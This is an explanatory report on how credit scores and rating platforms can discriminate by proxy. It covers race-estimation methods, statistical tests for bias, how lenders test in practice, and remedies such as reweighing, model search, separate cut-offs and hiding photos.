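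The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) cited research showing that a surname and an address together predict race better than either alone, and tested BISG on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. In that test, adding up each applicant's probability of being Hispanic overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4 percent, according to *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Rata Associates.

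Larger errors can arise when a tester turns the probabilities into labels. Suppose that, of 1,000 applicants, 100 have a 90 percent chance of being Black, 200 have a 50 percent chance and 700 have a 5 percent chance. The probabilities add up to 225 Black applicants. If the tester labels as Black only applicants with at least an 80 percent chance, the label covers 100 people, of whom 90 are Black, and misses the other 135 Black applicants. The people it covers tend to live in heavily Black neighbourhoods. If the lender charges more in those neighbourhoods, the test will overstate the price gap for Black applicants as a whole.

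The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for consumer lenders, commissioned a study that tested BISG on mortgage data. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* reports that the study found significant bias and high error rates. Lenders had an interest in that result because the CFPB was using BISG to look for discrimination in car loans, but BISG does have these problems.

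### A gap that ZIP codes hid

An address alone is a much cruder guide to race than BISG. VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) used ZIP codes to estimate race when it tested whether VantageScore 4.0 was calibrated. For both credit cards and first mortgages, the company sorted people into 17 score bands and compared the default rates of African American and Hispanic customers in each band with the band's overall rate. It used a chi-square test, which measures how far a difference exceeds what chance would normally produce. None of the 68 results reached the critical value of 8.844, and the company concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

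That critical value is strict because it keeps the risk of even one false alarm across 17 bands at 5 percent. For one band the usual value is 3.84, and 8 of the 34 results for African American customers exceed it, when chance alone would produce about two. The 17 results for each product add up to 37 for cards and 35 for mortgages, both above the 27.6 that chance would exceed only 5 percent of the time. So the company's own figures contain signs of a difference that its band-by-band test was poorly suited to detect. The default curves it published nearly overlap, however, so any difference in its data was small.

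ZIP codes can make a large difference look small. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with a score of 650, Black people were 14 percentage points more likely than white people to fall seriously behind on payments (61 percent against 47). Suppose that half of these people live in an eastern district that is 80 percent Black and half in a western one that is 20 percent Black, as in the earlier postcode example. At this score, 58.2 percent of people in the east and 49.8 percent in the west fall behind. A tester who knows only the districts has to count each person in the east as 80 percent Black and 20 percent white, and the reverse in the west. The estimated rates are then

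Black: 0.8 × 58.2 + 0.2 × 49.8 = 56.5 percent

White: 0.2 × 58.2 + 0.8 × 49.8 = 51.5 percent

Only 5 of the 14 points remain, the same 36 percent of the true gap that the score reproduced in that example.

VantageScore repeated in a 2022 document and in its 2024 assessment that its results were unbiased across ethnic groups. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the 2022 result and traced it mainly to the use of ZIP codes. The hidden error favoured Black borrowers in this case, but the same method would also hide an error against them.

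### Working out an adverse impact ratio

Once the tester knows or has estimated which group each person belongs to, they can measure the gap in outcomes between groups. Suppose a lender approves 2,400 of 4,000 white applicants (60 percent) and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants (42 percent). The adverse impact ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. With this many applicants, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.76. With a tenth as many, it would run from about 0.55 to 0.89.

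Using estimated race usually moves the ratio of approval rates closer to 1. Suppose the system approves 420 of 1,000 Black applicants and 2,400 of 4,000 white applicants, a ratio of 0.70. Suppose also that the estimated probability of being Black averages 80 percent for Black applicants and 5 percent for white applicants, so that the estimates add up to the correct total of 1,000 Black applicants. The tester would count 456 approvals among these 1,000 estimated Black applicants (0.8 × 420 + 0.05 × 2,400) and 2,364 among the 4,000 estimated white applicants, a ratio of 0.77.

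McCartan, Fisher and colleagues have developed a correction for such errors. It assumes that once a person's race and address are known, their surname does not help predict the outcome, so differences in outcome between surnames in the same place reflect race. In a test on North Carolina's voter file, the correction cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The assumption may hold less well in lending if, for instance, applicants with certain surnames are more likely to come from recently arrived families with short credit histories.

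Even an exact ratio of approval rates doesn't show how much more often the lender refuses one group than the other. A ratio of 0.70 can mean approval rates of 10 and 7 percent, with the two groups refused almost equally often, or rates of 90 and 63 percent, with one group refused nearly four times as often as the other. The ratio also doesn't show differences in interest rates or which input caused the gap.

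A low ratio of approval rates between two groups may reflect a real difference in creditworthiness, and a ratio near one can hide such a difference. If women are more likely to repay than men, a lender that approves both at the same rate may be holding women to a stricter standard.

For a score with no cut-off, testers often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 100 points, a 30-point gap gives a difference of 0.3. This measure also doesn't account for differences in risk between the groups.

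### Choosing which errors to count

To find out whether a gap in scores reflects risk, the tester compares the scores with what people later did. The tests in the table measure different things.

| Question | Test | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Do people with the same score carry the same risk, whatever their group? | Calibration | How people at each score repaid |
| Are reliable payers in each group equally likely to be marked as high risk? | False positive rate | How everyone repaid, including people the lender refused |
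| Does the score separate good and bad payers equally well in each group? | Area under the curve, by group | How everyone repaid, including people the lender refused |
| Do loans to each group earn the same return? | Profit test | Prices and repayments on approved loans |

Calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, so a tester who checks both will usually find that the score fails one of them. A company can then look fair by publishing only the test its score passes. The tester should choose which test to use before seeing the results and explain why it fits the decision.

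Calibration is a suitable test for decisions about cost, such as the price of a loan, because a score that overstates one group's risk makes its members pay too much. False positive rates are a suitable test for decisions that can harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as whom to investigate for welfare fraud. Both tests are relevant to loan refusals, because the lender wants to know how much risk a score represents and the applicant wants to know how often the lender turns away people who would have repaid.

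The false positive rate is harder to measure because nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A tester can look at the applicant's other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, or persuade the lender to approve a small random sample of people below its cut-off. Calibration tests also need such a sample to check whether the same score below the cut-off corresponds to the same repayment rate in each group. None of these tests will reveal a fault in the target, such as using spending to measure illness in a health score.

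### Finding the inputs responsible

Once a gap or an error turns up, the simplest way to look for a proxy is to calculate the correlation between each input and group membership. This works when the group's share rises steadily with the input, but it can miss an input that reveals membership for only some people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated records, about 20 percent of them from the group. The table shows three inputs, each designed to have a strong link to the group.

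| Input | Correlation with the group | Area under the curve | Group's share in the most revealing part of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with the group's share | 0.57 | 0.91 | 81% |
| Reveals the group only in a narrow range | 0.02 | 0.52 | 78% |
| Yes-or-no fact that is true of 1% of people | 0.16 | 0.51 | 74% |

The second input would pass a check based on correlation or on the area under the curve, for which 0.5 means no information. But people in the input's narrow range are nearly four times as likely as average to belong to the group, and a flexible machine-learning model can learn to treat that range differently.

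Sharma therefore proposes testing the most revealing range of each input. The tester divides the input into ranges, for example ten with equal numbers of people, calculates the group's share of the people in each, and compares the highest share with a threshold. Because the highest of ten shares will be high partly by chance, Sharma recommends comparing the lower end of that share's margin of error with the threshold instead.

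The threshold depends on the group's size. Let p be the group's share of everyone and B the strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common the range is among members of the group than among other people. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the range belongs to the group are

T/(1 − T) = B × p/(1 − p)

which rearranges to

T = Bp/(1 − p + Bp)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population (p = 0.5) and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent (p = 0.03). A fixed threshold of 95 percent would make the test much less strict about discrimination against small groups. The test would flag an input for the 3 percent group only if some range of its values were about 614 times as common among members as among others. For a group that makes up 80 percent of the population, a ratio of 4.75 would be enough.

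The result still depends on the choice of B. In Californian census data, Sharma found that the census category "some other race alone" made up 11.7 percent of the sample but at least 29 percent of people without a high school diploma. Education therefore counts as a proxy with B = 3, where the threshold is 28 percent, but not with B = 19, where it is 72 percent.

Sharma suggests setting B by comparison with inputs that lenders and regulators already accept, such as credit scores, which differ greatly between groups. That makes the test consistent with current practice but is no evidence that current practice is fair. Sharma tested the methods only on simulated and public data, and works for the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

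Estimated race weakens this test as well. If the estimated probability of belonging to the group averages 90 percent for members and 10 percent for everyone else, a range whose true share of members is 95 percent will appear to have 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86 percent, and the test will miss it. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold using the same calculation. The correction doesn't work for testing ZIP codes when race was estimated with BISG, because BISG already uses the address to estimate race. ZIP code, the best-known proxy for race, is therefore one of the hardest to test without self-reported data.

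### Inputs that pass alone and fail together

Several inputs can together reveal a person's group even when none does so alone. Suppose 12 percent of applicants belong to a group, and four yes-or-no facts are each three times as common among members as among other applicants. If the facts are unrelated to one another within each group, each one that is true of an applicant triples the odds of membership. The odds start at 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.14, and rise to about 11 when all four facts are true, which is a probability of about 92 percent.

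| Facts true of an applicant | Strength of evidence | Chance of belonging to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 29% |
| 2 | 9 | 55% |
| 3 | 27 | 79% |
| 4 | 81 | 92% |

With B = 19, the threshold is 72 percent. Each fact passes by a wide margin, but any three of them together fail.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from a well-known set of German credit records. No woman in these data was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so an applicant with both traits must be a man, though neither trait alone reveals sex. A model rated one male applicant a good risk for reasons that included these two traits. Changing his recorded sex would not have changed the decision, so a test that changed only that field would have found no bias, even though the reasons could apply only to men. The pattern may be a quirk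 of one data set, but a model trained on those data would still learn it.

Sharma's test examines one input at a time, so it cannot find combinations of inputs that act as a proxy. Ceccon and colleagues trained a second model to predict the group from all the inputs. This can find such combinations, but it does not show whether the score uses that information. In lending, the second model will nearly always predict the group to some extent, because groups differ in income and repayment history, which help to predict both race and default.

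A tester can check whether a score uses an input as a proxy by refitting the model with group membership included and seeing which weights change. In the earlier example of missed court dates, the weight on a criminal record falls by about a quarter.

A model with hundreds of overlapping inputs may spread the proxy effect across so many of them that no single weight changes much, so the tester should compare each group's average score under the two models. A tester who has the original model but not the training data can instead change an input and rerun the model, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. This test shows how much the input affects scores, but not how much of that effect comes from the input's link to the group.

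### How lenders test in practice

Lenders in the United States have tested for discrimination for decades, mostly out of public view. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this testing. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending laws described a dedicated team and a formal procedure. These laws don't cover sellers of credit scores, so VantageScore's published test was voluntary.

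Lenders usually begin by ranking their models by risk, and they give the most thorough tests to those that approve or price loans. Reviewers then go through the inputs, often sorting them into red (not allowed), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). They judge some inputs by common sense and test others for a high correlation with a protected characteristic, a test that Sharma's narrow-range input would pass. For the riskiest models, lenders also test outcomes, typically with an adverse impact ratio or a standardised mean difference, using race estimated by BISG.

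Testing practice varies widely. Interviewees said regulators had given no clear rules on how to run the tests or how large a gap between groups was too large. One lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treated a model as low risk if it did not make the difference worse. This is close to a calibration test, and a model could pass it while rejecting many people in one group who would have repaid. Another lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests for models built on ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify those models.

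Firms mostly tested for gaps by race and sex, although the law protects other groups. BISG has no equivalent for characteristics such as disability. The researchers also argue that having an accepted way to estimate race gives lenders a reason not to ask people their race, even where the law allows it.

Many firms keep race data from the people who build the models, and at some firms the builders could not see the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. A lawyer's firm let its builders run an automatic bias check that did not show them anyone's race, but limited the number of runs so that they could not infer the racial data from the results.

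When a model fails, most firms look for a less discriminatory alternative by removing one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models. If three inputs together reveal a person's group, removing any one of them may change little because the other two still carry most of the information. A few firms compared thousands of candidate models instead.

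Interviewees said lenders did this work mainly because government examiners might visit, and much less because of private lawsuits. After the interviews, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The bureau had already told its staff to stop examinations based solely on statistical evidence. Lenders therefore now have less reason to test car loans and credit cards, for which they also lack self-reported race. The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have left out their employers' worst practices. One engineer could not recall two institutions that tested for bias and searched for alternatives in exactly the same way, so one lender's passing result is hard to compare with another's.

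## Ways to reduce discrimination by proxy and what they cost

A lender that finds a gap between groups can change the inputs to its score, how it builds the model, the decisions it bases on the score or the data it collects. Rating platforms can also change what their users see. Each remedy addresses only some causes of the gap, and most reduce accuracy or trust or cost money.

### Dropping, adjusting and reweighting inputs

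The simplest remedy is to drop the input that acts as a proxy. In the earlier example, the postcode predicts risk only through its link to the group, so dropping it gives everyone the same predicted risk of 15 percent. Real inputs usually have some predictive value of their own. In the Californian census data where Sharma found that education can reveal race, dropping education from a model that predicts income lowered its area under the curve from 0.896 to 0.887. The remaining inputs can also partly replace the dropped one as a proxy.

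A lender can instead keep part of the input. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict default but also reveals age. If the lender counts every history over, say, ten years as ten years, the input no longer separates a 70-year-old from a 40-year-old, but it still separates both from someone new to credit.

Sharma's "feature adjuster" automatically changes a proxy so that it reveals less about group membership. A second model calculates a correction from the applicant's other inputs, and the lender adds it to the proxy. During training, the developer penalises the second model for large corrections and for a high share of group members in the most revealing range of the adjusted proxy. A smaller penalty on large corrections hides group membership better but loses more information. The developer needs data on group membership to train the model but not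 to score applicants.

| Version of the education input | Group's share in the most revealing range | Gain in area under the curve over dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, moderate corrections | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, large corrections | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.0011 |

The moderate corrections kept about three quarters of the input's value and brought the share well below Sharma's threshold of 28 percent. But the correction depends only on the other inputs, so a flexible model that has those inputs could in principle work it out and remove it. Education then passes a test that checks inputs one at a time, even though all the inputs together may reveal as much about race as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method does not address proxies formed by several inputs, and did not measure its effect on approval gaps.

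Pope and Sydnor's method adjusts the weights on all the inputs at once. The modeller fits the weights with the protected characteristic in the model, then gives everyone the same average value for it when calculating scores. In the earlier example of missed court dates, this narrowed the gap in average scores from 35 points to 27. The method removes the part of each weight that comes from the link to the group (g × d). It does nothing about noisy scores, faulty records or real differences in risk.

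*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) proposes a variant that scores every applicant as if they were white. If the score simply adds up its inputs, this shifts everyone's score by the same amount and does not change their ranking. But if debt predicts default differently for Black and white borrowers, everyone is scored by the rule that fits white borrowers. The method also needs members of both groups at each value of an input. Few white students attend historically Black colleges, so the effect of attending one cannot be separated from the effect of race, and Lam would remove or replace that value.

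The drawback of both versions is that the score ignores information that helps predict default. If 20 percent of minority customers and 10 percent of majority customers default, but the score predicts 15 percent for both groups, majority customers pay for part of the minority's defaults.

Both versions also use race to build the model, but two applicants with identical files get identical scores, which Lam argues satisfies the ban on disparate treatment. But a lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the lending industry do not think they can use demographics directly to build a model, even to reduce discrimination.

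*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that giving an algorithm access to race is sometimes the best way to offset biased data. For example, a model that knows a person's group can give arrests less weight if police arrest that group's members more readily. This works when only the inputs are biased. If the model is also trained to predict arrests, knowing race helps it reproduce the bias in policing.

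### Changing how the model learns

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training, so that group and outcome are no longer related. The weight of a case is

weight = default rate of everyone ÷ default rate of the group

for people who defaulted, and the same ratio of repayment rates for people who repaid. In the postcode example, with two groups of equal size, 15 percent of all customers default. A minority defaulter counts as 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75 of a case and a majority defaulter as 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5 cases. Both groups now have a default rate of 15 percent in the training data, and the weight on the eastern postcode falls from 6 points to zero.

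Amsterdam used a similar correction for its welfare model, and it worked in a test on past cases but not in the live pilot. Reweighing also corrects every difference between groups as if it were a fault in the data. This is right if the difference arose because inspectors caught one group more often, but if one group really does default more, the new score understates its risk.

Adversarial training uses two models. One predicts default, and the other predicts each person's group from the first model's workings. The developer penalises the first model whenever the second predicts well. An engineer told Black and colleagues that a method of this kind had been far more effective than removing inputs one at a time. But default is related to race, so an accurate score always contains some information about a person's group, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to hide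 it.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tested both methods on 20,000 applications to a lender in southern Europe and reports that they reduced disparity with little or no loss of predictive performance. Reweighing raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered the area under the curve from 0.734 to 0.723. Adversarial training gave a ratio of 0.84 and an area of 0.765. These figures are weak evidence because the study's results are inconsistent. Its ratio and its gap in approval rates imply that the original model approved only about 17 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other. Since about 85 percent of applicants repaid, such a model could classify at most a third of applicants correctly, yet the study gives its accuracy as 78.5 percent.

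### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer can also train many models in the ordinary way and use group data only to choose among them. This works because many models can be about equally accurate. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as which records to train on, and a lender has little reason to prefer one borderline applicant to another.

Suppose a lender wants to make 1,000 loans, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. It can easily choose the first 900 borrowers, 520 from group A and 380 from group B, and 36 of the 900 will default. For the last 100 loans, it has 100 borderline applicants from each group, all with a 10 percent risk of default.

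| Model | Approved from A | Approved from B | Gap | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 80 borderline applicants from A and 20 from B | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 46 |
| Takes 50 from each | 570 | 430 | 14 points | 46 |
| Approves both groups equally | 500 | 500 | 0 | 46.8 |

Moving from the first model to the second adds no expected defaults. To close the gap completely, the lender has to accept all of B's borderline applicants and none of A's, and then replace 20 people from A who have a 9 percent risk with 20 from B who have a 13 percent risk. This adds 0.8 expected defaults. A real model without group data could rarely sort people so neatly.

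*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) works out when narrowing the gap in approval rates must reduce accuracy. It measures accuracy as the share of good payers a score approves minus a penalty for the share of defaulters it approves. With the two shares weighted equally, a perfect score gets 1. Suppose each group has 500 people, of whom 90 percent would repay in one group and 80 percent in the other. A perfect score approves exactly those people, so its gap is 10 points. The most accurate way to remove the gap is to refuse 50 of the first group's 450 good payers. The score then approves 800 of the 850 good payers and no defaulters, so its accuracy is 0.94. Any score with accuracy below 0.94 therefore has an alternative with no gap that is at least as accurate.

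Real scores are far below that level; one of Black and colleagues' interviewees used 0.5 as an example on a closely related measure. A lender therefore cannot argue that narrowing a gap always reduces accuracy. But building the ideal alternative requires knowing in advance who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn that such models may not be available in practice.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally hard in general, although a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find one that comes close. For scores that are weighted sums, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a program that looks for the smallest gap within limits on both kinds of error. The program uses a fixed set of records, so a smaller gap there may not carry over to new applicants. A rule that memorises past applicants can look perfectly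 accurate and equal on their records. Laufer and colleagues therefore think that courts should ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform well on people it has not seen.

Retraining is simpler and avoids much of that problem. Laufer and colleagues trained up to 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and tested it on another. On census data about who earns over $50,000, the gap fell by 4.5 points for one type of model, by 1.7 for a second, which performed slightly worse, and by up to 1 for a third, which performed slightly better. On a small set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. The model they picked often did not have the smallest gap on new records. A lender that searches in good faith may therefore reject a model that later proves fairer, which is a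 reason not to punish it for that choice.

To decide when a search has gone far enough, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, bound what one more model could add:

expected gain ≤ chance that the next model is better × smallest gap so far

After 100 models, the chance that another model would have a smaller gap is at most 7.4 percent under the formula, with 95 percent confidence. If the smallest gap so far is 10 points, one more model should narrow it by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is 0.1 points. A lender could show a court this calculation to defend its decision to stop searching.

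In their experiments, the actual gains shrank much faster, to hundredths of a percentage point per additional model after about 60 models. Otherwise similar models often had gaps about 20 points apart, while their accuracy differed by less than 5 points. Training about 4 million models would have cost roughly $165 on rented computers. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, and training on more records makes models more alike and more expensive to train. None of the three data sets recorded defaults, and the models instead predicted income, employment and whether a lender had made a mortgage.

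The main drawback of searching for a less discriminatory model is lost accuracy, and lenders differ in how much they will accept. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common standards for an acceptable alternative: it performs within one or two points of the current model, it performs within the current model's margin of error, or it still beats an earlier version. Some lenders accept no loss. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees questioned this, because lenders let an aging model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it. Business managers usually make the final decision.

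*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases, so companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one. Federal law would now do little to enforce that duty for car loans and credit cards, though some states still recognise disparate impact. A search also cannot fix a bad target or add information that the files lack. Narrowing the gap for one group may widen it for another, as happened to parents in Amsterdam.

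### Separate cut-offs for each group

A lender can keep the same score but use a different cut-off for each group. Suppose a cut-off of 10 percent risk approves 70 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. To approve 60 from each, the lender might refuse ten people from A with a 9 percent risk and accept ten from B with a 12 percent risk. This adds only 0.3 expected defaults, and the lender can set the gap in approval rates exactly.

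The legal objection to a cut-off that depends on race or sex is that it is disparate treatment in American lending. In the European Union, the Court of Justice's Test-Achats ruling stopped insurers from using sex to set prices, even though sex predicts claims.

The moral objection is that the lender refuses a person with a 9 percent risk and accepts one with a 12 percent risk because of the groups they belong to. Defenders can reply that equal scores do not always mean equal risk. If earlier discrimination has made a group's records look worse than its members are, a single cut-off holds them to a higher standard. This reply is stronger for courts, where arrest records reflect policing, than for American credit. Credit scores understate Black borrowers' risk on average, so a lender that corrected the scores would be stricter with them. Coots and colleagues found this when they added race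 and gender to a lending model. A lower score cut-off for Black borrowers therefore needs a different defence, such as repairing the effects of past discrimination or reducing mistaken refusals of people who would repay.

Separate cut-offs also don't make the score more accurate. In the earlier example of a score that is lenient to a group but harsh on its good payers, the lender refused 270 good payers from group B. If it accepted everyone the score had marked as risky, it would also lend to 330 people who would default. The defaulters may be worse off too, because defaulting damages their records.

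### Rent, bills and bank records for people with thin files

Better data could help the lender tell those 270 people from the other 330. The data usually proposed are rent, utility bills and cash flow. Phone and electricity companies often don't report on-time payments to the credit bureaus, but unpaid bills reach the files through debt collectors. Somebody with no loans can therefore have a credit file that shows one missed bill but not the hundred they paid.

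More information does not help everyone. By the earlier formula for noisy signals, a more reliable record raises estimates for applicants who look good and lowers them for applicants who look bad. Blattner and Nelson estimated that more precise scores would therefore raise approvals far less among the poorest quarter of applicants than among minority applicants.

The effect of adding rent and utility payments to credit files also depends on which payments are reported. If landlords and utilities reported only on-time payments, nobody's file would gain a negative entry, although a lender might become suspicious of people with no record of such payments. If they also reported late payments, people who pay late but whose debts never go to a collector would look less creditworthy. That would probably hurt Black borrowers and people from poor families most, because they fall behind more often.

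Rent, utility and cash-flow records have a clearer link to repayment than most other new data, but they can still act as proxies for race if they also reflect income, which differs by race. Lam treats them as measures of creditworthiness that avoid this problem. Researchers whom Lam cites have found that people who apply for credit with an anonymous email address, buy cigarettes or write "please" and "promise" in an application are worse credit risks, but applicants can hardly be expected to know that or think it fair.

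The evidence on who gains remains indirect. Blattner and Nelson simulated more precise scores and did not follow a lender that adopted new records.

### Names, photos and first reviews

Rating platforms can reduce discrimination by changing what users see before they decide. In *Detecting and Mitigating Discrimination in Online Platforms*, Luca and Svirsky (2020) recommend withholding names, photos and other signs of race until after a deal. Airbnb moved photos of hosts and guests to a later stage of booking after an experiment that Luca and Svirsky ran with Edelman. Hiding photos alone is not enough, because the accounts in that experiment had no photos and names still produced a gap of 8 points. Luca and Svirsky also cite research on eBay in which buyers discriminated by race when a photo of a baseball card showed the seller's hand.

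Anonymity can reduce trust in sellers. In *The Cost of Anonymity in the Sharing Economy* (Jaeger and Efendić, 2025), 380 participants viewed profiles of real hosts from Couchsurfing, where travellers stay for free, with some of the photos removed at random. Participants were less willing to stay with hosts who had no photo, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, partly because they trusted those hosts less. Even hosts with unattractive photos did better than hosts without one. In 461 shared car journeys advertised in Germany, drivers with a photo charged about 9 to 11 percent more than comparable drivers without one.

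This suggests that a minority seller who hides their photo may lose more than they gain. Jaeger and Efendić cite estimates of 2.7 to 10 percent for the price gap between white and minority hosts on Airbnb, but their experiments included few non-white hosts, so they did not directly test what happens when a minority host hides a photo. A missing photo may also look suspicious mainly because most other profiles have one. If a platform hid everyone's photo, travellers could not infer anything about a particular seller from a missing photo, though they might trust the platform as a whole less.

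Instant booking lets a qualified guest book a home immediately, before the host sees their profile, which removes the decision in which hosts discriminate. If half the hosts on the earlier home-rental platform used it and the rest behaved as before, the gap in acceptance at the first request would fall from 20 points to 10. By the fourth request, the gap would be 0.7 points, compared with 11.2 without instant booking, because B's members would get their first reviews much sooner.

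On Airbnb, hosts must opt in to instant booking. Luca and Svirsky suggest making it the default, since many people keep whatever setting they are given. This would also bring in hosts who would rather refuse some guests and might give those guests worse reviews. The most prejudiced hosts would probably opt out. Airbnb had not published the effect of its changes when Luca and Svirsky wrote, so nobody outside the company could check how much the changes had helped.

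A platform could also help newcomers directly, for example by paying for a discount on a first stay or covering the host's losses if a new guest causes damage. Cui and colleagues' experiments suggest that one review would help Black guests a lot. The platform would bear the cost, and some hosts might collect the discount for stays that never happened. First reviews would help less where an advantage keeps growing, as on the teaching platform, where returning students caused most of the later gap. Biased ratings would also remain a problem, though asking a simpler question can reduce the bias, as the change from stars to thumbs did on the home-services platform.

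### Better scores or fewer missed payments

Critics of these remedies argue that scores mostly reflect inequality that begins elsewhere. Bakker and colleagues' findings on missed payments and where people grow up strongly support this for American credit scores. Neither a fairer model nor a lower cut-off makes people less likely to miss payments. The health score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is an exception because it was originally designed to predict the wrong thing.

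The main reason to improve scores is that lenders now refuse some people by mistake. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would close about half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Better neighbourhoods help children over many years, which is too slow for a 30-year-old with a thin file who needs a loan now. Refusals also feed into later scores, so a good payer who gets a loan today builds a record that the next lender will see. However, the estimate is for an ideal score, and even that would leave about half of the gap.

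Some changes outside the score could work sooner than changing where children grow up. For example, paying a young person's overdue phone or electricity bill before it reaches a debt collector would keep it off their credit report. It is less clear that this would also make people more likely to pay later bills, because differences in income explain little of the gap in late payments.
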